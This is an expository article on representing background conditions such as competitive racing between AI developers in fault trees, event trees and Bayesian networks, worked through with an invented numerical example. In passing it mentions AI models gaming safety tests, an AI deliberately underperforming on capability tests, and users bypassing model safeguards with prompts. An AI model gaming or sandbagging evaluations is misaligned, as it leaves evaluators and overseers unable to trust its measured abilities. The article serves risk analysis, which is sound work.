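# Encoding Background Conditions in AI Fault Trees, Event Trees and Bayesian Networks

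## Background conditions and the three kinds of risk model

A risk model is a structured description of how some harm could happen, usually with a probability for each step. Safety engineers have built such models for missiles, nuclear plants and spacecraft since the 1960s, mostly as fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its causes, while an event tree works forwards from a starting event to its possible outcomes. Analysts also use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing how the probability of each variable depends on other variables. People who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to use all three.

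One difficulty in applying these methods to AI is that a fault tree for a power plant mostly concerns valves, pumps and operators, while much of the worry about AI concerns the circumstances in which companies build it, such as competition that pushes developers to hurry or governments that set few rules. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a well-formed risk scenario should specify these "contextual pre-conditions", along with the starting hazard, the intermediate events, the barriers that may fail and the final harm. Analysts can represent such conditions with four standard devices, which are house events and inhibit gates in fault trees, conditioning branches in event trees, and parent nodes in Bayesian networks. The four devices do not all give the same answer from the same numbers.

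### Proximate events and background conditions

A proximate event is a direct step towards the harm, such as a safety test missing a dangerous flaw or an intruder getting into a company's systems. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is one example. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the breach forced his company to pause model training. The breach happened at a particular time, and people could trace its effects.

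A background condition is a state of the world that does no harm by itself but changes how likely harmful events are, such as racing between developers or weak regulation. Both contributed to the decision by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to rewrite its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks on 24 February 2026. The new policy dropped a pledge to stop training a model above a certain level of capability unless the company could be certain of its safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who gave racing as a reason, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also cited weak regulation, saying that government action on AI safety had moved slowly and the political climate was hostile to new rules.

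Rewriting the policy changed a barrier from a fixed commitment to a flexible one, but did not itself hurt anyone or defeat a safety test. Whether the change made the world more dangerous is disputed. In a later version of the policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Even on Anthropic's argument, racing is a background condition, because it changes how much a given safeguard is worth.

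An hour-by-hour reconstruction of a catastrophe would include the moment when the test missed the flaw but no moment called "racing", though racing might explain why several of the moments went badly. The distinction between proximate events and background conditions does not depend on importance. News coverage often mixes the two. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes both models that game their safety tests and the dependence of such testing on companies' voluntary cooperation. A model gaming a particular test is a proximate event, while the voluntary basis of testing is a background condition that would persist even if every model passed honestly.

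Writers on AI risk have not always separated background conditions from direct causes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into four categories: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It calls the race an "environmental/structural" cause and the others intentional, accidental or internal. The list works well for a general overview, but adding up the probabilities of the four categories would count some catastrophes twice, because a race can lead to catastrophe through a rogue AI or an industrial accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides risk into AI-driven, AI-enabled and sociotechnical categories, and explicitly warns that they overlap and are not independent risks.

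The opposite mistake is to leave out background conditions. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted only large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" as catastrophic. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) objects that this wording overlooks indirect and contributing causes, which can lead to catastrophe through long causal chains.

### Fault trees

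Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. One of the standard guides is the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, which Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) prepared for NASA.

The analyst starts with the top event, the unwanted outcome whose probability the tree is used to calculate, and identifies the immediate events that are necessary and sufficient to produce it. The analyst then repeats this step for each of those events, stopping at basic events, which are assigned probabilities and not broken down further.

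Gates join the levels. There are two basic types:

- An **AND gate** produces its output only if all its inputs occur. In one of the handbook's examples, a power line goes dead only if two fuel cells and a battery all fail.
- An **OR gate** produces its output if at least one input occurs. A valve may be closed because the hardware failed, because someone made a mistake, or because a test is under way.

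If two inputs A and B are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other, the arithmetic is short:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The multiplication in the first line is wrong unless the two inputs are independent, and a background condition that affects both can make them dependent.

A fault tree also lists the distinct ways the top event can happen. A cut set is any set of basic events that together bring it about, and a cut set is minimal if removing any event would leave too few to do so. Suppose that a dangerous model does damage if testing misses its flaw AND either the monitoring system is switched off OR the system is on but misses the signs. The tree has two minimal cut sets, one containing the missed flaw and the switched-off monitor, the other the missed flaw and the missed signs. Both contain the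 missed flaw, so an analyst can tell without any probabilities that better testing would help against either.

In such a tree, racing would sit several steps below "testing missed the flaw", and many analysts will have stopped before they reach it. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to "think small", and give the example of a dry tap. The immediate cause is that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. The real reason may turn out to be that the water company has shut off the supply, but the analyst should get there by checking each length of pipe on the way. By the same rule, the next step down from "testing missed the flaw" is something like "the test did not cover the relevant behaviour" or "the model recognised the test".

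More fundamentally, the inputs to a gate should together be necessary and sufficient for its output. Racing isn't necessary for a failed test, because careful developers in no hurry sometimes miss flaws, and it isn't sufficient, because hurried developers sometimes find them. Racing changes the probability of a failed test, which AND and OR gates cannot represent directly.

### Event trees

An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches forward in time. Each fork is a question, usually with a yes-or-no answer, and each complete path is a scenario with its own ending. In an AI example from Touzet and colleagues, a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can write highly convincing phishing messages. The first question is whether anyone adapts it for cyberattacks. If someone does, the second is whether existing defences detect the new method. If they do not,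 the third is whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. Depending on the answers, the scenario ends in a minor disruption or a widespread failure of the power grid.

To get the probability of a path, the analyst multiplies along it. Each factor is a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that certain others have happened. For the worst path in the phishing example, taking the release as given, the product is:

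P(adapted) × P(not detected, given adapted) × P(infrastructure hit, given adapted and not detected)

When several paths lead to the same ending, the analyst adds their probabilities. Because each probability in a path can depend on everything earlier in that path, an event tree can represent more context than a plain fault tree. But event trees can get large, and one with ten yes-or-no questions can have more than a thousand paths.

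Stamatelatos and colleagues choose between a fault tree and an event tree based on what the analyst already knows. They use a fault tree to find the causes of a known unwanted outcome, and an event tree to find the consequences of known starting events. Large risk assessments need both. Analysts often lay out the overall sequence of events in an event tree, then use a separate fault tree to work out how likely each safety system is to fail at its branch point.

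### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network consists of variables, called nodes, and arrows between them, with no gates or paths. A node can stand for an event ("safeguards fail") or a state of affairs ("the AI is misaligned"), and the notation is the same for both. If an arrow runs from one node to another, the probabilities of the second depend on the state of the first. The arrows cannot form a loop.

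Each node that has arrows coming in needs a table with its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Each node without incoming arrows needs only its own probabilities. From these the analyst can recover the probability of any complete state of the world by multiplying one entry per node:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

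The vertical bar means "given", and the parents of a node are the nodes with arrows to it. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the risk of an AI-enabled cyberattack depends jointly on the model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the target's vulnerability. If each of those three has two states, the table for the attack has eight rows. The analyst can also reason against the direction of the arrows, for example by entering the fact that an attack has occurred and calculating how much more probable this makes it that the attacker was well resourced.

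A background condition fits easily into a Bayesian network, because the network's probability tables can record that an event's probability moves from 0.1 to 0.5 when the condition changes. But someone has to fill in those tables, and there is little historical data for advanced AI. Someone also has to decide where the arrows go, and Touzet and colleagues call the graph itself a strong assumption that is difficult to validate fully.

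### What lies outside the analysis

Every analyst leaves some causes out of a model. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise deciding what lies outside a fault tree before constructing it, and documenting any later change. Some of what is left out will still affect what is inside. For example, a pump needs electricity even if the analyst doesn't model the power station. Stamatelatos and colleagues call such a connection an interface. An analyst who excludes an interface has to define its state, for instance that the power is on, because the probabilities inside the tree make sense only on that assumption.

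The handbook recommends always showing the interfaces and their assumed states on the tree. This shows readers where the analysis stops and lets others later replace the assumption with a proper model of the interface. The scope should also include the components' initial states and the period under study. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a fault tree as a snapshot of a system at a given time, in a given configuration and within a given boundary.

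If the system is one AI company's safeguards, racing is an interface much like the power supply. It affects the safeguards from outside, and no single company controls it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own. Good practice would therefore be to write the assumption on the tree, for example "assumed: developers racing throughout 2027".

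Experts make this assumption even if nobody writes it down. An expert who estimates how often testing misses a dangerous flaw is assuming something about how much time the testers have. Two experts who assume different levels of competition, and so different amounts of testing time, will give different numbers, and their disagreement will look like one about testing itself.

But writing the state down may not be enough. The handbook also tells analysts to go into more detail where they cannot show that an event is independent of the others, as when two systems share a power supply. Similarly, racing may well affect testing, monitoring and oversight at once.

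### Defining racing

"Developers are racing" is too vague, as it stands, to have a probability. Stamatelatos and colleagues require the description of a fault to include both what the undesirable state is and when it occurs, and they want specific criteria for the top event. For a cooling system, success might mean that two of three pumps start and then run for 12 hours, which an observer can easily check.

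Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace of development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, already questioned whether the four agreed on what "slow" means and whether they would follow through. Without criteria for deciding whether racing had stopped, a forecaster who had put the probability of racing at 0.9 the day before would not have known whether to change that estimate.

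The companies have the same trouble. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 contains commitments that depend on what its competitors are doing, for example on whether any of them will soon develop a "highly capable" model. Anthropic concedes in the policy that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether the relevant scenario applies. The term "highly capable" is also tied to a threshold meant to detect when AI dramatically speeds up AI research, and Anthropic writes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

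A usable definition might be that racing holds in a given calendar year if at least three of the five developers with the most computing power each release a new flagship model within 60 days of a rival's. This definition is crude, because it would miss a race to build models that companies keep for internal use, the 60-day cut-off is arbitrary, and it turns a matter of degree into a yes or no. But two people could each give it a probability and find out at the end of the year whose was closer.

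Safety testing is deliberately left out of the definition. If racing were defined as the state in which companies cut corners on safety, the claim that tests fail more often under racing would be partly true by definition, and the model could no longer show how much competition contributes. The period should cover the time when the safeguards have to work, because the chance of a race at some point in the next ten years differs from the chance of one next year.

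### The running example

The devices can be compared using a small invented case in which a developer has already trained a model with a dangerous flaw. The model causes a catastrophe only if three safeguards all fail: testing before release, monitoring after release, and oversight by an outside body. R denotes the condition that developers are racing during the period in question, and T, M and O denote the failures of testing, monitoring and oversight.

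- Racing has a probability of 0.3, so the probability of no racing is 0.7.
- Under racing, each safeguard fails with probability 0.5.
- Without racing, each safeguard fails with probability 0.1.
- Once it is clear whether developers are racing, the three failures are independent. Someone who already knows the state of the race learns nothing about monitoring from hearing that testing has failed.

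All of these numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. The 0.3 in particular is not an estimate of conditions in 2026. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years, and reports insiders' view that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. The results are also not estimates of total risk from AI, because the example assumes that the dangerous model exists. A full assessment would also have to estimate how likely that is.

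How often does testing fail overall? The answer is an average over the two states of the world, with each state weighted by its probability:

P(T) = P(R) × P(T | R) + P(no R) × P(T | no R)

P(T) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22

In a hundred such worlds, on average, 30 would have racing, and 15 of those would have a failed test. The test would also fail in 7 of the 70 worlds without racing, which makes 22 failures in all. Monitoring and oversight have the same numbers, so each also has an overall failure probability of 0.22.

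The failure rate in the example is either 0.5 or 0.1, depending on the world, and the average of 0.22 does not show which applies. Someone deciding what to do about the model would want to know how likely catastrophe is and what would change if racing stopped.

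## House events: fixing a condition as true or false

The simplest way to put racing into a fault tree is to add it as a house event, an input that the analyst fixes at true or false before solving the tree. The name comes from the symbol, which looks like a small house.

The term "house event" has two meanings. In fault-tree handbooks, it is something that normally happens and isn't itself a fault, such as a rocket passing from one phase of flight to the next. It belongs in the tree because some faults do damage only once it has happened. In software for solving fault trees, a house event is a switch that an analyst can turn on without believing the event is normal or even likely. Racing could be either kind: someone who thinks AI developers will almost always race could draw it as a normal circumstance, while someone with no opinion could solve the tree with racing on and again with it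 off. Readers need to know which meaning is intended, because "racing: true" could be a belief or a supposition.

### How a program prunes the tree

Russell, Atwood and colleagues (1993), in *SAPHIRE Technical Reference Manual*, describe how one program handles these switches. SAPHIRE is a set of programs that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to assess risks at nuclear plants, and the one that solves fault trees was then called IRRAS. Before it looks for minimal cut sets, IRRAS goes through the tree from the top gate down and checks every gate for inputs with a fixed setting. It then applies these rules:

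| Setting of the input | At an AND gate | At an OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| True | Drop the input | The gate becomes true |
| False | The gate becomes false | Drop the input |
| Ignore | Drop the input | Drop the input |

The first two rows follow from the definitions of the gates. At an AND gate, an input that is certain to occur makes no difference, and one that cannot occur rules out the output. At an OR gate, an input that is certain to occur guarantees the output, and one that cannot occur makes no difference. The "ignore" setting treats an event as if it had never been in the tree.

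A gate that becomes true or false is a fixed input to the gate above it, so setting a single house event near the bottom can remove a large part of the tree. If the top gate becomes true, IRRAS has nothing left to solve and displays the message "The TOP event has occurred (TRUE)!" If the top gate becomes false, IRRAS displays a message that the top event cannot occur.

Programs normally require the analyst to designate house events specially. IRRAS lets the analyst use any event as a house event, and also switch off a whole subsystem.

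### The running example with a switch

In the running example, racing raises each safeguard's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.5. A house event can't make this change directly because it can only include or exclude other events, so the extra failures under racing need their own event.

Suppose that each safeguard can fail in two ways. It may fail ordinarily, with probability 0.1, or it may fail because racing is on AND someone cuts the safeguard short. If the two ways are independent, the probability c of being cut short has to satisfy the OR formula:

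0.1 + c − 0.1 × c = 0.5

c = 0.4 / 0.9 = 4/9

The whole tree is then:

- Catastrophe = T AND M AND O
- T = ordinary failure of testing OR (racing AND testing cut short)
- M = ordinary failure of monitoring OR (racing AND monitoring cut short)
- O = ordinary failure of oversight OR (racing AND oversight cut short)

Racing appears three times, but it is one event with one setting.

**Racing set to false.** Each AND gate containing racing becomes false, and the OR gate above drops it. Only the three ordinary failures remain, and they form a single minimal cut set:

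P(catastrophe | no racing) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

**Racing set to true.** Each AND gate drops racing and keeps "cut short", so every safeguard can now fail in either way and has a failure probability of 0.5:

P(catastrophe | racing) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Catastrophe is 125 times as likely with the switch on. An analyst who wants a single figure can weight the two results by the probabilities of racing and no racing:

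P(catastrophe) = 0.3 × 0.125 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0375 + 0.0007 = 0.0382

One mistake is to connect racing directly to the OR gates, so that testing fails if there is an ordinary failure OR racing. Setting racing to true would then make all three safeguards certain to fail, and the program would calculate the catastrophe as certain. To avoid this, racing has to be placed under an AND gate with an event that has its own probability.

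The "ignore" setting can also mislead. Racing is an input to AND gates here, and an AND gate drops an ignored input just as it drops a true one. An analyst with no view on racing who chose "ignore" as a neutral option would get 0.125, the same result as setting racing to true.

The arithmetic can also go wrong after pruning. With racing on, the tree has eight minimal cut sets, because each of the three safeguards can fail in two ways. Fault-tree programs often use the rare event approximation, which adds the probabilities of the cut sets. This works well for nuclear plants, where the probabilities are tiny. Here it gives 0.161 instead of the exact 0.125, because it counts some cases more than once, such as those where a safeguard both fails ordinarily and is cut short. A model in which safeguards fail half the time needs the exact calculation.

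### What a switch cannot do

The figure of 0.3 appears nowhere in the tree. A house event holds no probability, so each run gives an answer that is conditional on the setting, and the analyst has to do the weighting separately. If p is the probability of racing, the weighting comes to:

P(catastrophe) = 0.001 + 0.124 × p

The 0.001 and the 0.124 come from the tree, but p has to come from elsewhere. The 0.124 is the gap between the two runs, and it can also serve as a measure of how much racing matters.

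With k conditions, the tree may need up to 2^k runs, one for each combination of settings. That is 8 runs for three conditions and 1,024 for ten. A computer can easily solve a small tree a thousand times, but the analyst would also need a probability for each combination. Multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities would give wrong values if, for example, racing and weak regulation tend to occur together.

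In SAPHIRE, an analyst can save a group of house event settings under a name, as a flag set, and attach it to a fault tree (Smith, Knudsen and Wood, 2009, *Advanced SAPHIRE*). One flag set might hold "racing true, weak regulation true" and another "racing false, weak regulation true". Flag sets can also set house events separately for each accident path in an event tree, a use that *Advanced SAPHIRE 8* (Smith, Knudsen and colleagues, 2016) lists among the main topics of the course.

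A flag set can make an event true, false or ignored, but it cannot change a probability, for example from 0.002 to 0.1. Smith and colleagues direct analysts to use a change set for that. A change set could raise the failure probability of each of the three safeguards from 0.1 to 0.5. The answer would again be 0.125, without the rather artificial event with probability 4/9. But racing would no longer appear on the tree. A reader would see three safeguards that each fail half the time, and would have to find the change set to learn why.

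### Conditions held fixed in a published AI risk model

The same thing happens in models without house events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to estimate the harm from AI misuse over one year. The analyst describes a scenario with a particular kind of attacker, target and attack method. Experts then estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. All these estimates are conditional on the scenario.

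*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees and demand a ransom. The scenario also fixes the companies' defences: they handle the fundamentals of security well and are somewhat more advanced in a few areas.

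In these models, Murray and colleagues set the level of AI help deliberately, like a switch with three positions. They calculate the risk with little or no help from AI, with the best AI available in October 2025, and with an AI that can reliably do every task in the two sets of hacking tests they use. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm is higher with the best AI of the time than with little or no AI help, and significantly higher again with the AI that can do every task. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

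Other circumstances stay the same in every run:

| Circumstance | Setting in the models | Estimated risk if the setting is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' access to the AI | Complete, whatever safeguards the AI has | Too high |
| New defences in response to AI-assisted attacks | None | Too high |
| Early steps such as reconnaissance | Certain to succeed, in some scenarios | Little affected, since failures count as fewer attempts |
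| Causes of success that the models omit | Never operate | Too low |
| Tests of the AI's abilities | Accurate | Too low, if the tests miss abilities |

Complete access is a true input to an AND gate because an AI-assisted attack needs it, so it can be pruned from the calculation. The omitted causes are false inputs to an OR gate and can be pruned too. Bayesian networks often include a small "leak" probability for unlisted causes. Murray and colleagues set this probability to zero for simplicity.

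Some of these settings are easier to defend than others. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues justify assuming complete access by citing reports that users can still use prompts to bypass the safeguards of even the most advanced models. They add that if safeguards improved, the analysis would need to include the probability of access explicitly. If only half of attackers could get past the safeguards, the risk added by AI would be roughly half as large.

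The models increase attackers' AI capability but leave out new defences, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That is reasonable for the AI of 2025 but harder to accept for the run with the most capable AI, since defenders would probably have that AI too, and more time to prepare.

The fixed setting in the last row of the table may affect the result more than any quantity the experts estimated. Testers can underestimate an AI because they don't try hard enough to bring out its abilities, or because the AI deliberately performs badly. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expect that if a model included the chance of such underestimates, it would dominate every other parameter.

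The cyber models have no separate factor for racing between AI developers. Racing could still affect the results by changing how soon the most capable AI arrives and how much effort goes into its safeguards, both of which the models take as given.

### House events nobody drew

Murray and colleagues state their fixed assumptions in the text, but many analysts don't. An unstated assumption acts as a house event that nobody drew. Once the program has set racing to true and pruned it, each safeguard in the remaining tree fails half the time. An analyst who took racing for granted and never thought to draw it would produce an equivalent tree, so the calculation alone wouldn't reveal whether the assumption was deliberate.

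A reader who doesn't know that a house event has fixed a condition can easily misread the result. In the running example, reading 0.125 as the overall probability of catastrophe would overstate it more than threefold, and reading 0.001 that way would understate it by a factor of 38.

Hidden switches can also contradict one another. Suppose that the expert on testing imagines a race and answers 0.5, while the experts on monitoring and oversight imagine calmer conditions and each answer 0.1. The product, 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, is not the probability of catastrophe with racing, the probability without it, or the weighted average of the two. Murray and colleagues warn of a similar problem when analysts break a step into small parts, because experts may picture different mechanisms for each part and the combined estimate may then describe no coherent scenario. A house event that appears under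 all three safeguards prevents the inconsistency about racing because it has the same setting everywhere.

Software can also set events to false automatically, where the analyst may not notice. Russell and colleagues explain that when the analyst tells IRRAS to discard anything below a certain probability, the program sets every event below that limit to false. This saves a lot of computing and usually does no harm, but it treats improbable events as impossible.

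There are still good reasons to fix a condition, provided it is done openly. One reason is that nobody may have a credible probability for it. Any real figure for racing would be controversial, but the results of 0.125 and 0.001 don't depend on it, so two people who disagree about racing can accept both and apply their own weights. Someone who puts the probability of racing at 0.9 would get an overall probability of about 0.113 from the same two runs.

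The average can also be the wrong number for a decision. A company that wants to know whether its safeguards would be good enough in a race should use 0.125, because the average of 0.0382 includes calmer conditions that are irrelevant to that question.

Fixing conditions also reduces the number of estimates each expert has to give. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues needed 50 from each expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability. Asking for every estimate both with and without racing would have doubled that to 100, and three such conditions would have brought it to 400. They already had trouble finding experts, and nine of the 43 they approached agreed to take part. Fixing most conditions and varying one or two may be the only practical way to get careful estimates.

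Recording a setting also helps later readers see when to run the model again. In the cyber models, "state of the art" means an AI at the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 55% of the tasks in one of the two sets of tests. Much stronger models came out in 2026. Because Murray and colleagues recorded the setting, a reader can see that this AI is no longer state of the art and that the estimates for current AI need updating.

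## Inhibit gates: letting a cause act only under a condition

With a house event, the analyst must apply the 0.3 probability of racing by hand after solving the tree. An inhibit gate includes that probability in the tree. The gate has a single input, which causes the output only if a stated condition holds. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to the method, defines the inhibit gate as a special case of the AND gate, and Stamatelatos and colleagues keep that definition. Analysts draw the gate as a hexagon and write the condition, or "conditioning event", in an ellipse to its right.

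Both handbooks give the example of a catalyst. Many chemical reactions go to completion only when a catalyst is present, so the reagents are the input and the presence of the catalyst is the condition. Stamatelatos and colleagues add the example of an O-ring, a sealing ring that fails when it is too cold to stay pliable. The input is a low temperature, and the condition is that the temperature is below the critical value for the material. The catalyst is the clearer example because it is separate from the reagents, while the O-ring's input and condition both describe the temperature.

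The hexagon makes no difference to the arithmetic. Russell and colleagues explain that the IRRAS program processes an inhibit gate as an AND gate and treats the conditioning event like any other basic event, with its own probability. The symbol is there for readers, who can see at a glance which input is the cause and which is the circumstance. The probability of the output is:

P(output) = P(condition) × P(input | condition)

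The program assumes that all basic events are independent, so it multiplies the probabilities of the input and the condition. The analyst therefore has to enter the input's probability given the condition. For a safeguard under a racing condition, that probability is 0.5, not the overall average of 0.22.

Unlike an event, a condition also has no frequency. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, writes that analysts often give enabling conditions a fixed probability, such as a proportion of time, with no rate of occurrence. Suppose developers train a dangerous model once every five years on average and are racing 30% of the time. Dangerous models then appear during a race 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 times a year. This treatment suits background conditions well because the condition lets some events through but produces none.

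### When the ellipse holds a fraction

Both handbooks describe another form of the gate, in which the input is a necessary cause of the output but not always a sufficient one. The ellipse then holds the fraction of cases in which the cause produces the effect:

P(output) = P(cause) × P(output | cause)

The number in the ellipse is now a conditional probability. It doesn't describe a separate event that could happen without the cause.

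Both forms can represent a race that leads someone to cut testing short. In the ordinary form, "testing cut short" is the input, with probability 4/9, and racing is the condition, with probability 0.3. In the fraction form, racing is the input, and the ellipse contains the fraction of races that lead someone to cut testing short, 4/9. The product is 0.133 in both forms.

The fraction form is easier to defend in this case because it applies only to worlds with racing, which are the only worlds the 4/9 was meant to describe. Taken literally, the ordinary form treats "testing cut short" as an independent event that also occurs in 4/9 of the worlds without racing but does no damage there. However, a reader who sees only a number in an ellipse can't tell whether it is the probability of a condition or the strength of a cause, so the label should state which it is.

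### One gate above the whole tree

The tempting way to add racing to a finished fault tree is to put a single inhibit gate at the top. The three safeguards go underneath, each with its failure probability under racing, and the ellipse says "developers are racing":

P(catastrophe) = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375

The correct figure is 0.0382, so the error is less than 2% and few people would notice it. But the tree now makes racing necessary for catastrophe, whereas in the running example racing only makes catastrophe more likely. All three safeguards can also fail in a calm world, with probability 0.001, and the gate leaves out that possibility.

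The mistake matters most when someone uses the tree to decide what to do. Setting racing to false makes the top event impossible in the tree, so ending the race appears to remove all the risk, when it would actually reduce it from 0.0382 to 0.001. A one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is still worth spending money to reduce, but this tree would show no benefit from better testing once the race was over.

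The error in the total can also become large. The gate leaves out the probability of no racing multiplied by the probability of catastrophe without racing. This product is small in the running example because the safeguards are much better without racing. If each safeguard failed with probability 0.3 without racing, instead of 0.1, the gate would still give 0.0375, but the correct answer would be 0.0564, so about a third of the risk would be missing. The error is also large if racing is rare. With the original safeguards and a racing probability of 0.01, the gate gives 0.00125 and the correct answer is 0.00224.

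A worse version of the mistake is to ask experts how often each safeguard fails, without mentioning racing, and put their answers under the gate. Those answers will be near the average of 0.22, which gives 0.3 × 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.22 = 0.0032. This is too low by a factor of 12, because the averages already allow for the chance that there is no race, and multiplying by 0.3 allows for it again.

Some conditions do belong above a whole tree. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) built a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Near the top are six conditions that must all hold, including that an AI can reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself, that containment fails, and that human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail. Whether such self-improvement is possible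 is a fact about the world, not an event, but an AND gate is still right because their scenario can't happen without it.

Placing the condition at the top is right only because Barrett and Baum restrict the tree to superintelligence that arises through self-improvement. In a tree for AI catastrophes of every kind, the same condition would be one contributor among several, and placing it at the top would rule out all the other routes. The gate belongs lower down if the top event, as the analyst has defined it, could happen without the condition.

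### One gate for each safeguard

Moving the inhibit gate down to the places where racing has its effect fixes this. It gives the tree from the section on house events, in which each safeguard fails ordinarily (0.1) OR someone cuts it short under racing (4/9), except that racing now has a probability of 0.3. Users of Bayesian networks call this pattern a noisy-OR.

For any condition that raises a failure probability, the equation behind the 4/9 becomes:

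c = (P(failure with the condition) − P(failure without it)) / (1 − P(failure without it))

The tree now gives the correct 0.0382 in a single run, but only if the three inhibit gates refer to the same racing event.

### Shared and copied events

A drawing of the repaired tree has three ellipses marked "racing" but doesn't show whether they stand for one event or three. A fault tree need not be a tree, since the definition in *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) allows gates to share inputs. For basic events that are not independent, the paper recommends replacing them with small subtrees that have their common cause as a shared node.

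Sharing works because of a rule in Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements: R AND R equals R. Consider the case in which someone cuts all three safeguards short. The tree describes it as:

(R AND testing cut short) AND (R AND monitoring cut short) AND (R AND oversight cut short)

By the rule, the three Rs become one, so the calculation multiplies by 0.3 once. Russell and colleagues list this rule among the simplifications that IRRAS applies when it expands a tree. If each gate has its own copy of R, the program treats R1, R2 and R3 as unrelated events and can't merge them. It then multiplies by 0.3 three times, which gives 0.027 instead of 0.3.

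The results differ a great deal:

| What the three safeguards share | P(catastrophe) |
|---|---|
| Nothing: each has its own copy of racing | 0.0106 |
| Racing only | 0.0382 |
| Racing and a single "cut short" event | 0.134 |

The copied version gives less than a third of the correct answer. It includes cases where developers are racing for the purposes of testing but not of monitoring, which makes no sense if racing is a state of the whole industry. The error is hard to find by checking the tree piece by piece, because each safeguard still has the correct overall failure probability of 0.22 and only the combined probability is wrong.

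Copies of a condition can get into a tree by accident. A team modeling testing may call the condition "racing", while a team modeling monitoring calls it "competitive pressure". Russell and colleagues explain that IRRAS connects the parts of a tree by name and reports an error if two gates have the same name but different contents. It cannot detect that two different names mean the same thing. Copies also cause errors when someone calculates what would happen if the race ended. Switching off only one of the three copies gives 0.0048 instead of 0.001.

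Even a correctly drawn tree can produce the wrong number if someone solves it in a spreadsheet, one gate at a time from the bottom. This method calculates 0.22 for each safeguard and multiplies the three figures, which gives 0.0106 again. The multiplication treats the figures as independent, although all three depend on the same race. The analyst has to simplify the Boolean expression for the whole tree before multiplying.

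Models without gates can contain an equivalent error. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that simpler models of cybersecurity risk often treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated, and so miss dependencies between them.

Sharing too much is also an error, as the last row of the table shows. If a single "cut short" event sits under all three gates, all three safeguards fail whenever one is cut short. That might be a fair model of a single company whose management orders cuts everywhere at once, but in the running example the three failures are independent once the state of the race is known. For each event, an analyst has to decide whether one occurrence would affect several safeguards or only one.

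### The eight minimal cut sets

The eight minimal cut sets are the same combinations of failures as with racing switched on, but most of them now include racing as well:

| Testing | Monitoring | Oversight | Contains racing? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure | Ordinary failure | Ordinary failure | No | 0.0010 |
| Cut short | Ordinary failure | Ordinary failure | Yes | 0.0013 |
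| Ordinary failure | Cut short | Ordinary failure | Yes | 0.0013 |
| Ordinary failure | Ordinary failure | Cut short | Yes | 0.0013 |
| Cut short | Cut short | Ordinary failure | Yes | 0.0059 |
| Cut short | Ordinary failure | Cut short | Yes | 0.0059 |
| Ordinary failure | Cut short | Cut short | Yes | 0.0059 |
| Cut short | Cut short | Cut short | Yes | 0.0263 |

We can use this list to tell a necessary condition from a contributing one without any probabilities. A necessary condition is in every minimal cut set, while a contributing condition is in some but not all. Racing is in seven of the eight, so it is a contributing condition. In the tree with a single gate at the top, racing was in the only minimal cut set, so it was necessary.

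Adding the eight probabilities gives about 0.049, which is 29% too high because of the same double counting as in the house-event tree. Russell and colleagues describe a common alternative to simple addition, the minimal cut set upper bound:

1 − (1 − C₁) × (1 − C₂) × … × (1 − C₈)

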